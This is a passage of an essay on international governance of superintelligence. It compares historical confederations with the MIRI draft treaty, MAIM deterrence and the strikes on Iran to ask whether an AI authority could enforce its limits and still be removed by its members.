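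In *The Federalist 15* (1787), a newspaper essay supporting the new US constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. He reasoned that governments can impose penalties through courts or armies, but that court officers cannot arrest a state. He concluded that a union that makes laws for states rather than individuals can enforce them only by war.

*The Federalist 16* (1787) argues that a state that broke the rules would seldom be alone, and that the offenders would unite for their common defence. A large offender could win over its neighbours by claiming that everyone's liberty was in danger, and foreign powers would be glad to help it. The stronger coalition would win, whether or not it was upholding the law, and Hamilton expected the first such war to dissolve the union. But he thought it more likely that nobody would fight, because states that had obeyed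 would prefer to copy the offender, and "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". He believed that a union with an army large enough to prevent this would immediately become a military despotism, and the American states could not have paid for such an army.

Hamilton's remedy was for the union to govern individuals directly through its own courts and officials. If a measure needs the states' help, a state can defeat it quietly by doing nothing and making excuses. Under Hamilton's plan, a state would have to stop federal officials by an open and illegal act, which judges and voters might refuse to support. He accepted that such resistance might still succeed if the federal government became tyrannical.

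The corresponding step for an AI authority would be to license companies and prosecute their executives directly, instead of asking governments to do it. A government that wanted to race would then have to arrest the inspectors or overrule a court, and other states would notice. But Hamilton counted on judges and citizens feeling some loyalty to the union. Chinese or American judges seem unlikely to close their own country's leading laboratory on the orders of a world body. Hamilton was also writing to win a vote, and he neglected milder means that later unions tried, such as trade sanctions.

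### The end of an indissoluble confederation

The German Confederation, founded in 1815, joined nearly forty states in a common defence. Article 5 of the *Final Act of the Viennese Ministerial Conferences* (1820) declared the Confederation indissoluble and barred any member from leaving. Its assembly, the Diet, consisted of envoys who voted as their governments instructed. If a member broke its obligations, the others could carry out a "federal execution", in which troops contributed by the members occupied the state and, if necessary, took over its government.

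The Diet used this power against small states such as Brunswick in 1830. In 1866 it confronted Prussia, which dominated the Confederation together with Austria. Prussian troops had forced the Austrian governor out of Holstein, a duchy the two powers had taken from Denmark. Austria asked the Diet to mobilise the federal army within fourteen days, the step before an execution, and the Diet agreed by 9 votes to 6. *The Spectator* reported on 16 June that the Prussian envoy immediately declared the Confederation dissolved and announced that Prussia would lead a new one without Austria. Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, had already warned the smaller governments that he would treat a vote for Austria as a declaration of war.

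Before the federal army could assemble, Prussia sent demands to Hanover, Saxony and Hesse and invaded all three the day after they refused, according to John Osborne's *Prussia declares war on the German states of Hanover, Saxony, and Hesse*. Hanover won a battle on 27 June but soon had to surrender, and it ceased to exist as a separate state. Prussia's victory over Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July decided the war, according to *Bismarck's Diplomatic and Military Gamble through British Eyes*, from the archive German History in Documents and Images. The archive's edition of the *German Federal Act* dates the official end of the Confederation to the peace treaty of 23 August, ten weeks after the vote.

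These events closely match Hamilton's forecast. A large member defied the union, found allies inside it and a foreign one in Italy, and destroyed it in the first war of enforcement. The majority in the Diet could not save the union, because votes did not measure strength. Madison had warned that a third of the people could conquer the other two-thirds if that third had most of the trained soldiers and the wealth.

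Prussia both resisted enforcement of the German Confederation's rules and ended the Confederation. The smaller states gained little freedom, since many of them were soon part of a Prussian-led federation with far more central power. The state best able to overthrow an AI authority might likewise want to run the next one.

### Sanctions and withdrawals in the League of Nations

Governments set up the League of Nations in 1920 to prevent another world war. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, let any member withdraw on two years' notice if it had fulfilled its obligations. Article 16 required members to cut all trade and financial relations with a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. The League had no troops, and in 1921 its members agreed that each would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

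Japan's army seized Manchuria, in north-east China, in 1931. The League of Nations Assembly adopted a report rejecting Japan's case in February 1933, with only Japan voting against. Members imposed no sanctions, and Japan gave notice of its withdrawal from the League the next month. Germany, which wanted to rearm, announced that it would also withdraw that October.

League members did act when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Within seven weeks most of them had banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped buying Italian goods. But they went on selling it oil, coal and steel, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France did not want to drive Mussolini into an alliance with Hitler. The United States, a major oil producer, was outside the League and might have replaced any oil members withheld. Italy took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, members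 lifted the sanctions in July, and Italy left the League the following year. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later wrote that Mussolini had said an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. If that is true, League members could have forced Italy out of Ethiopia by withholding oil, but chose not to.

These states were protected by the remaining members' unwillingness to act, not by having left, since Article 17 of the Covenant allowed sanctions against non-members too. The same governments removed the League very easily. In April 1946 they met in Geneva, voted to dissolve it and transferred its property to the United Nations. The League is the clearest example of dismissal among these cases, but it had failed at its main task.

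### How the United States closed the exit

By then the American states had long since replaced Congress under the Articles. Legally, the change needed the consent of all thirteen legislatures, but under the new Constitution's own terms, ratification by nine states was enough to bring it into force among them. Eleven had ratified it when the new government began work in 1789. North Carolina joined that November, and Rhode Island in May 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Sargent calls the change a political revolution. The states removed the perpetual union of 1777 without a war, even though its rules gave each state a veto.

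The Constitution gave the federal government most of what Hamilton had asked for. It could tax people and imports directly, raise an army and enforce its laws in its own courts. States could no longer tax imports for their own revenue or keep troops in peacetime without Congress's consent, although they kept their militias. Sargent estimates that federal taxes brought in about 2 per cent of national income a year in the 1790s, nearly all of it from import duties. In 1790 the federal government took over the states' war debts. People who had lent money to the states now depended on federal taxes for repayment, so they had a reason to support those taxes.

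The Constitution did not mention secession, and whether a state could leave remained unsettled for seventy years. In 1832 South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void within its borders. It had to do so publicly, as Hamilton had foreseen, and Congress responded by authorising force and reducing the tariffs. South Carolina then backed down, so the dispute did not settle whether a state could leave.

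In the winter of 1860–61 seven southern states declared their secession, mainly to protect slavery. The federal army had about 16,000 men, most of them in the West, and could not have stopped the states from leaving. In Texas the commanding general agreed to withdraw his troops and gave up the forts before the state's voters had approved secession, according to the US Supreme Court's *Texas v. White* (1869). When President Lincoln asked the remaining states for 75,000 militiamen in April 1861, four more seceded. Hamilton had predicted that too, when he wrote that an offending state's neighbours would join it once the union used force.

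The union survived because the states that stayed were much stronger and were willing to fight. They had about 22 million people, against 9 million in the eleven seceding states, more than a third of whom were enslaved. The seceding states thus had 29 per cent of the population, well below the half at which a coalition in the earlier nine-state example becomes too strong for the others to stop. Even so, the war lasted four years and killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

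The Supreme Court ruled on secession after the Civil War, when Texas sued to recover some bonds. The Court could hear the case only if Texas was still a state, and it held that Texas had never stopped being one. It reasoned that the Articles had made the union perpetual and the Constitution had made it "more perfect", so a state could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States". This is awkward as legal history, because the states had replaced the Articles by ignoring the clause that contained the word "perpetual". The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Texas v. White* (2006) says that the Court "sided with the victors in the war". That seems right, because Texas had lost and the judges themselves wrote that its position "could only be maintained by arms".

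The Civil War closed off secession, but voters could still replace the president and Congress, and three-quarters of the states could still amend the Constitution, even to abolish the federal powers used to win the war. An AI authority that could not let defectors leave would need to remain removable in similar ways.

### Switzerland's short war

Switzerland before 1848 was a league of cantons, each with its own troops, customs posts and foreign treaties. In 1845 seven conservative Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance, the Sonderbund, because they feared attacks by their liberal Protestant neighbours. The alliance threatened to become a second union inside Switzerland, though it did not propose to leave. In July 1847 a majority of cantons in the Swiss Diet ordered it to disband. It refused, and that November troops from the other cantons defeated it in less than four weeks, with about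 a hundred deaths.

The seven cantons had around a fifth of the Swiss population, so the majority could win using only the troops its members contributed. Two cantons, Neuchâtel and Appenzell Innerrhoden, stayed neutral and sent no soldiers. The Diet fined both for this, which was practical only because the majority had already won. The League never tried to punish members for failing to help with enforcement.

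Switzerland's 1848 constitution moved customs duties to a new federal government, gave it a parliament that citizens partly elected, and banned political alliances between cantons. Most of the cantons defeated in the 1847 civil war voted against the constitution, but it applied to them anyway. It also forbade the federal government to keep standing troops, and no canton could keep more than 300 without permission. The Swiss thus closed the exit without giving the federal government a standing force. The army still consisted mainly of cantonal contingents, and a large enough group of cantons could have withdrawn them.

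### A union that fines its members and lets them leave

The European Union makes laws that bind people and companies directly, as Hamilton recommended. National courts apply them, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that disobey. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply with a ruling on asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary.

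Yet Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets any member state leave by giving notice, without explaining why. If the state and the EU have not reached an agreement after two years, the state leaves anyway, unless it and all the other members agree to extend the talks. Britain gave notice in March 2017, after a referendum, and left on 31 January 2020. Its official budget forecaster assumed that leaving would lower long-run productivity by about 4 per cent, but nobody suggested using force to keep Britain in.

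The EU therefore shows that an authority can enforce rules against states without being able to stop them from leaving. But its enforcement depends on members wanting to stay. The Commission could recover Hungary's fines because Hungary was due to receive EU money, and national courts apply EU law because their own legal systems require it. A government that no longer valued membership could escape both by leaving, so the EU is a poor model for stopping a defector. A fine of €1 million a day comes to €365 million a year, while a gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions. A state that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would pay the fine or give notice that it was leaving.

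Enforcement against the EU's largest members has also been weak. In 2003, when France and Germany were both breaking the limit on budget deficits, EU finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines. In 2011, during the euro crisis, Sargent compared the EU's finances with those of the United States under the Articles, because in both the members held the power to tax and many important decisions needed unanimity. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Returning to Sargent* reads his lecture as an implicit warning that a shared currency without shared taxes and spending is unstable. The EU has since borrowed jointly on a large scale, but it has neither broken up nor become a federation like the United States. A union can evidently remain between those two outcomes for decades if its members can tolerate some disobedience.

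### The Soviet right to secede

From 1924, the Soviet Union's constitutions gave every republic the right to secede freely, but the Communist Party ran all the republics and would have treated any attempt to use the right as a crime. There was no procedure for leaving until April 1990, when Moscow passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote of the republic's electorate, a transition of up to five years and the consent of the central parliament. Lithuania had declared independence the month before, and the law seemed designed to stop other republics from following.

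The Soviet central government used a chokepoint against Lithuania before it used soldiers. From April to early July 1990 it cut off the republic's oil and much of its gas, until Lithuania agreed to suspend its declaration of independence during negotiations. In January 1991 Soviet troops attacked the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and fourteen civilians died, but Lithuania did not give in.

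By then Russia, the largest republic, had turned against the central government. Its government under Boris Yeltsin held back tax revenue, much as the American states had done in the 1780s. In August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power and save the union. Some of their commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt failed within three days. Ukraine voted for independence on 1 December. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, although it had more than three million soldiers and the world's largest stock of nuclear weapons.

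This is good evidence for Hume's view that rulers depend on the opinions of the people who carry their weapons, but weaker evidence that states could remove a strong AI authority when they needed to. The union had lasted 69 years, including decades in which no member could have left, and it fell only after its own leader had relaxed censorship and allowed competitive elections. Russia, its strongest member, also wanted it gone. If Russia had backed the central government, Lithuania would probably have stayed in the union for much longer.

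### Did enforcement close the exit?

The seven unions differ in the features that Hamilton thought important.

| Union | Did its law reach individuals? | Main revenue | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States under the Articles | No | Requisitions | Soldiers that states supplied | States replaced it, 1788–89 |
| German Confederation | No | Members' contributions | Members' contingents | Prussia destroyed it, 1866 |
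| League of Nations | No | Members' contributions | None | Members dissolved it, 1946 |
| United States from 1789 | Yes | Import duties | Small army and state militias | War closed the exit, 1861–65 |
| Switzerland from 1848 | Yes | Import duties | Cantonal contingents | War had settled the issue, 1847 |
| European Union | Yes, through national courts | Mostly members' contributions | None | Britain left, 2020 |
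| Soviet Union | Yes | Taxes | Very large standing army | Republics dissolved it, 1991 |

The two unions that kept their members permanently had direct rule and their own revenue. Neither had a large standing force when the question of leaving became urgent, and the one union that had one broke up. A table with seven rows cannot prove that standing forces are harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that they are what stops members from leaving.

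In Switzerland, the majority defeated the Sonderbund before it wrote the federal government's new powers, so those powers cannot have caused the victory. Both the victory and the powers came from a majority that wanted a closer union and was strong enough to impose one. In the United States, direct rule and federal taxes came 72 years before the Civil War. They probably helped to prevent secession, because a government that can tax can also borrow, and the North had to pay for a long war. But they would not have prevented it if millions of northerners had not thought the union worth fighting for.

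That willingness may have come partly from federal power. Two generations of Americans had used the federal post, sold goods under federal tariffs and voted in federal elections. Hamilton hoped for this when he wrote that the union must address the "hopes and fears of individuals". If he was right, enforcement and shared identity strengthened each other. Seven cases are far too few to separate their effects.

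Governments elsewhere have had power over a territory without holding it by force. Canada taxes its citizens directly and has an army, but Quebec held a referendum on independence in 1995, in which 50.6 per cent voted to stay. Canada's Supreme Court ruled three years later that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. Britain agreed to let Scotland vote in 2014. Czechoslovakia split peacefully into two countries after its federal parliament voted to do so in 1992.

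These cases seem to differ from the American one in whether those who remained thought they could live with the departure. Most people in the EU thought they could manage without Britain, while Lincoln's supporters believed that secession would destroy the United States. If a member left an AI authority to build superintelligence, the authority would be closer to Lincoln's position, because the remaining members would share the danger. It would therefore have a strong motive to prevent members from leaving, even if it had no more formal power than the EU.

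All this evidence comes from a small, selected group of unions. People remember the confederations that became great powers or collapsed dramatically, and pay less attention to the many that faded away. Writers have also chosen examples to suit their case. In a campaign essay, Hamilton cited the ancient Lycian and Achaean leagues as the best of the old confederacies, while admitting that only traces of their history survived. The cases are not independent either, since the Swiss copied their two-chamber parliament from the American one.

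The unions that held together also protected trade, defended borders, delivered letters and paid pensions, so they could reward loyal members and gave people several reasons to want them to survive. An authority that only limited AI would have fewer benefits to offer or withdraw, and few citizens would feel attached to it. Members could leave or abolish it without losing their common market or their defences. For the same reason, it might struggle to find anyone to fight for it when a powerful state decided to race.

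## Enforcement by member states without a central force

If nobody would fight for the authority itself, it could rely on states that want to protect themselves. In this design, an agreement sets the limits, and members enforce them with their own spies, sanctions and, as a last resort, bombers. The members never place these forces under a common command, so no central force could turn on them. The most detailed example is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI.

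### A council of two

The draft creates an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep a register of AI chips, approve training methods and coordinate inspections. The technical body would have no troops, and members' intelligence agencies would do much of the work of finding violations. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

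The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council also adopts the budget, so either of its two member governments could easily halt the technical body by refusing to agree to one. Other countries would have no such easy way to disable it.

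Article XIV gives the same two countries control over the agreement's text. The Council sends its proposed amendments to all members, who may suggest their own and discuss the agreement at a conference every three years. But an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it. If eighty states had joined, the United States and China could rewrite the agreement over the objections of the other 78, who could change nothing without the consent of both.

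An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, spread power much more widely.

| | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China, which may add others |
| Ordering a surprise inspection | Majority of the Council | Both must agree |
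| Recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds of the Council | Both must agree |
| Adopting the budget | All members, one vote each | Both must agree |
| Paying for it | All members | Council members |

Scher and colleagues give two fair reasons for the later design: it reflects who actually has power over AI, and an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve changes. A council of fifteen could have voted to inspect an American data centre, but it could not have forced the United States to let inspectors in. However, under the later design most members lose any means of dismissing the people in charge, and they would need permission even for fairly small projects. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and sixteen H100s running at full speed would reach the lower figure in about a week.

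### When a member may attack

Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to start. The draft's definitions treat all unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the member does not have to show that anyone wants to build it. Members could therefore act against a government that trained an oversized model for its army, although any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

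Together with the articles on disputes and inspections, Article XII sets out roughly this order of escalation:

1. A member raises its concern. The suspected member must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. The Council may order an inspection, and the suspected member must open the site within 24 hours.
3. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
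4. Members sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware and the facilities that support it.

In an emergency, a member may go straight to the last step. It must avoid harming civilians where practicable, and it may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or changing a government. It must also publish a statement of its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

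The attacker has to stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council then reviews the action and can impose penalties if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

Members do not need a vote before attacking. This avoids delays like the 89 days the Security Council took to discuss North Korea's withdrawal, but it leaves the attacker to judge its own evidence. The later review would restrain most members more than the two strongest. If Brazil bombed a data centre on poor evidence, the Council could order sanctions, but the United States could probably veto any finding against itself for doing the same, since the Council needs consensus.

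Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Lawyers dispute how far Article 51 allows a state to strike first, and a rival's training run would be an unusually weak case for doing so. The promise not to retaliate would not restrain a target outside the agreement, and would probably do little to restrain one inside it. Scher and colleagues accept that states will defend themselves as they see fit, regardless of any treaty. They prefer to put the threat in writing because a clear threat deters better and written limits may discourage misuse.

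### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse some of these measures, particularly concentrating chips in a few places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, but they argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to prepare for that. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and that narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

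The comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon and think its owners could dominate everyone else. It is weaker for people who expect slow progress, because they would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a distant and uncertain danger. It also does not address whether members could end the agreement if it went wrong. Even if a halt were better than a race in 2027, it could still leave most countries under rules they could neither change nor escape in 2047.

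### Why treaties without an enforcer tend to be shallow or small

The draft relies on states to punish one another, even though each could leave the punishing to others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, noted that states obey most treaties even though they are rarely punished for violations. They thought this was probably because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them, and not because enforcement hardly matters, as some scholars had inferred. They called a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have behaved without it. In a deep treaty, a state gains more by cheating while others comply, so deterring it takes a larger penalty.

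A ban on superintelligence would require much more change from the United States and China than from a country with no AI industry. If 78 of 80 members could not have trained a forbidden model anyway, the compliance rate could be 97.5 per cent even if the other two were both cheating.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how many countries would join an agreement that any of them could leave. In a simple version of its argument, there are 100 identical countries, and each one that restrains itself bears a cost and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Members restrain themselves only while they gain from it as a group.

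If the cost is 3.5, a treaty with four members is stable. Each member gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and if one left, the other three would give up restraint and it would lose that gain. A fifth member would do better to leave, because it would gain 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member but 4 if it left and benefited from the other four's restraint without restraining itself.

| Cost of restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain if all 100 took part | Total gain under the treaty |
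|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 9,650 | 386 |
| 95.5 | 96 | 450 | 432 |

Nearly everybody joins when the treaty can achieve little, and hardly anybody joins when it could achieve a great deal.

An agreement on superintelligence may be easier to enforce than one on pollution. A country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from the others' emissions cuts, but a country that leaves to build superintelligence may destroy itself along with the others. As in the first section's toy calculation, an agreement among states that thought the danger high enough would need little enforcement, but Downs and Barrett's pessimism applies in full to states that think the danger is small.

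Barrett also studied a way around the problem, which is to restrict trade with countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and once enough countries had joined, the rest had a reason to follow. Scher and colleagues would similarly let only members own or operate AI chips and factories that could, if unsupervised, contribute to superintelligence. This would attract countries that have to buy their chips abroad, but it would have less effect on the United States, which would lose little by being cut off.

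### The mutual threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect powerful states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that no superpower would trust a rival with sole control of a superintelligence, so each would disable the other's project before it succeeded. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to the bombing of data centres. If each side expected this, neither would try to build superintelligence.

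States can make such threats without a global authority, so the problem of removing one does not arise. Each state also decides for itself what it will tolerate. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to make the arrangement safer by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack, placing data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. Above all, they want to deter AI research carried out entirely by AI.

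In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the objection, among others, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project its rivals destroy, so it may as well try. In the deterrence condition, L is then close to zero, and even a small chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Fred Iklé made the same objection to responses that only return a cheater to where it started.

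Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The racing state must spend money protecting its data centres, which slows its research, and it reveals its intentions to other states by refusing all talks. That is a reasonable argument that the threat would cause delay, but a determined state can start again after each attack. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of escaping sabotage, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five will succeed.

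Spies may also misjudge how close a rival is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are easy to count but that new algorithms can matter as much. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than American ones. A state might overlook such an advance, or attack a rival that was stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud service. Spying could also make matters worse, since an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can steal its methods.

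Even careful governments would probably make such a mistake eventually. Suppose two rivals each judge once a month whether the other is about to succeed, and each judgement has a 1 per cent chance of being a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is then 91 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. That is true, but it is a reason to prevent the race rather than police it. Under the MIRI draft, a worried state could ask for an inspection before acting. It would also have more time, because the limit is meant to be well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

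Critics disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how much time a saboteur would have. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, has warned that AI doing its own research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja put the usual estimate at months to years. If the shorter estimate is right, the trigger they propose comes too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) states the underlying assumption that rivals can observe some stage of progress and interrupt it in time.

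The balance between saboteurs and their targets could also change. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's work.

If developers learned to keep out spies and hackers, a rival could threaten them only with missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* describes this situation as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

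Some of the critics want to make an attack unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. Resilience would ease the fear of domination, but it would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that had escaped control.

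Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could lead to a treaty, because rivals who can wreck each other's projects may prefer inspections. They also doubt that wary states would accept a halt that nobody could enforce. On this view, the threat of sabotage is the penalty that Downs and his colleagues thought a deep agreement needs.

### The attacks on Iran

States have already used force in this way against a nuclear programme. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. The United States joined nine days later. The Security Council authorised neither attack. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks as a precedent for Article XII, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions the American strike under the heading "This method has worked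 before."

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk published that August, was more cautious, saying nobody yet knew how effective the attacks had been. The evidence since then is mixed. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of the enrichment plants known to be working. A year later, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reported that both Iran and the IAEA said Iran was not enriching uranium. So for at least a year, the attackers had stopped the activity they most wanted to stop.

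They had also lost track of the material Iran had already made. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since then, and it has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for up to ten weapons. The IAEA told its members in mid-2026 that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

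The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, a date given by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). In June, the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim deal that provided for IAEA supervision, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would happen. Five months later, Murphy reported that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

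Article XII requires an attacker to stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended. But inspectors cannot certify anything about a site they cannot enter, and a country that expects more bombing has a reason to keep them away from whatever is left. The attacker may also declare the threat over on its own, but a cautious government would hesitate to do so without evidence, so a single strike could turn into a series.

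The target must also believe that compliance will end its punishment, but when each state decides for itself whether to punish, any of them can reverse its decision. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to the limits.

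Timing would matter even more with AI. A data centre is large and hard to rebuild, like an enrichment plant, but a trained model could be moved and hidden, like the missing uranium. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If member states bombed the data centre after training had finished, the defector would still have the model and perhaps enough chips elsewhere to run it.

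Iran was also much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. Its case is fair evidence that strong states will sometimes enforce a limit against a weaker one without a central force, and that they can set back that state's program. It provides very little evidence about whether anyone could do the same to the United States or China.

### Who could stop the enforcers

In the nine-state example, the two largest states had 55 per cent of all strength, so the other seven could not stop them when they acted together. The imbalance in AI is greater, because the United States and China have received about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. The MIRI draft would also give votes only to these two states.

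These governments could misuse those votes without breaking the rules. The draft lets the technical body exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, subject only to the Council's veto. The two governments could appoint a compliant Director-General, obtain an exemption for a joint AI project and keep the limit for everyone else. The Council would decide any complaint from other members, who would still be subject to Article XII if they withdrew. Those members would have no procedure for dismissal, and overthrow would mean fighting two nuclear powers. Most members would therefore find such an authority almost impossible to remove, even though it would have no army of its own.

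Those members would have the most influence before they joined. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to sign only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave negotiators to decide who else sits on the Council. The Netherlands could use its control over lithography machines to bargain for a seat. Taiwan is in a weaker position, although it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the rules without formally joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which case it would probably have no vote.

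Rivalry between the United States and China gives smaller countries some protection, because each power has reasons to expose the other's abuses and to court smaller countries' support. If the two had a 10 per cent chance of falling out in any year, they would have a 65 per cent chance of doing so within ten years. But a quarrel that broke up their joint rule would also stop the Council from agreeing on inspections or penalties. The German Confederation ended this way, when Austria and Prussia went to war.

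Suppose the United States defects. It can veto an inspection of its own data centres and any finding that it has broken the rules. Article XII still allows China to act alone, but China's options are poor. It cannot do much by withholding chips. It could restart its own programme, but with far less computing power than the United States has. It could also try sabotage, or attack a country that has thousands of nuclear weapons.

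Let D be the harm China expects if the American project succeeds, and W the harm of a nuclear war. If an attack has a chance s of stopping the project and a chance e of leading to nuclear war, it is worth making only when

sD > eW.

If China thinks that American superintelligence would be a quarter as bad as nuclear war, an attack with a 60 per cent chance of success makes sense only if the chance of it causing nuclear war is below 15 per cent. If China thinks the two are equally bad, the attack makes sense at any chance of nuclear war below 60 per cent. China's threat to attack is therefore most credible when it is most afraid of superintelligence, which is also when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

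The United States would have more options if China defected, because it could stop chip exports to China and cut off Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. But China would still have nuclear weapons, its own chip industry and many chips already in place. Scher and colleagues recognise that keeping the world's chips makes breakout times short, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled both the chips and the factories. They decided against dismantling them because they want people to keep using existing AI, and they trust inspections and political will to stop rogue states. Inspections and political will may be enough against a state much weaker than the Council's members. If one of those members defected, the other would have to act before the defector could break out with its existing chips, and would risk nuclear war by doing so.

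## Withdrawal conditions and expiry dates

A member that is unhappy with the MIRI draft does not have to break it, because Article XV gives every member a right to withdraw. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues took the test for leaving from earlier arms treaties: as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. But it does not have to explain its reasons to the Security Council. Withdrawal would then work like this:

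1. The state gives the Coalition Technical Body twelve months' notice.
2. During those months, it helps inspectors and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to train or run AI above the limits once it has left.
3. It sends every cluster of more than 16 H100s, and all its advanced chipmaking equipment, out of the country to a custodian that the Council approves. Otherwise it must disable them permanently.
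4. After it has left, members may still use force against it under Article XII if they have credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

Long notice periods have precedents, such as the one year required by the Outer Space Treaty. Scher and colleagues could not readily find anything in earlier treaties that goes as far as the surrender of equipment. They want equipment surrendered because one departure could start a race, and because they think nobody, member or not, should be able to build superintelligence.

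### Leaving the membership but not the prohibition

A former member would have less freedom over its hardware than a current one. Members can keep thousands of chips in monitored data centres, run existing AI on them and, with approval, train models using up to 10²⁴ operations. A former member could keep no cluster larger than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a country with 100,000 of them would give up roughly $3 billion worth of chips, and its companies and hospitals would lose whatever they used the chips for.

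In return, a state that withdrew would escape interviews with its researchers and surprise inspections, of which the draft allows up to 20 a year in each country. It would also no longer be legally required to ban research on better algorithms. But Article XII applies to non-members too, so other states could still attack it if they thought the research was aimed at superintelligence.

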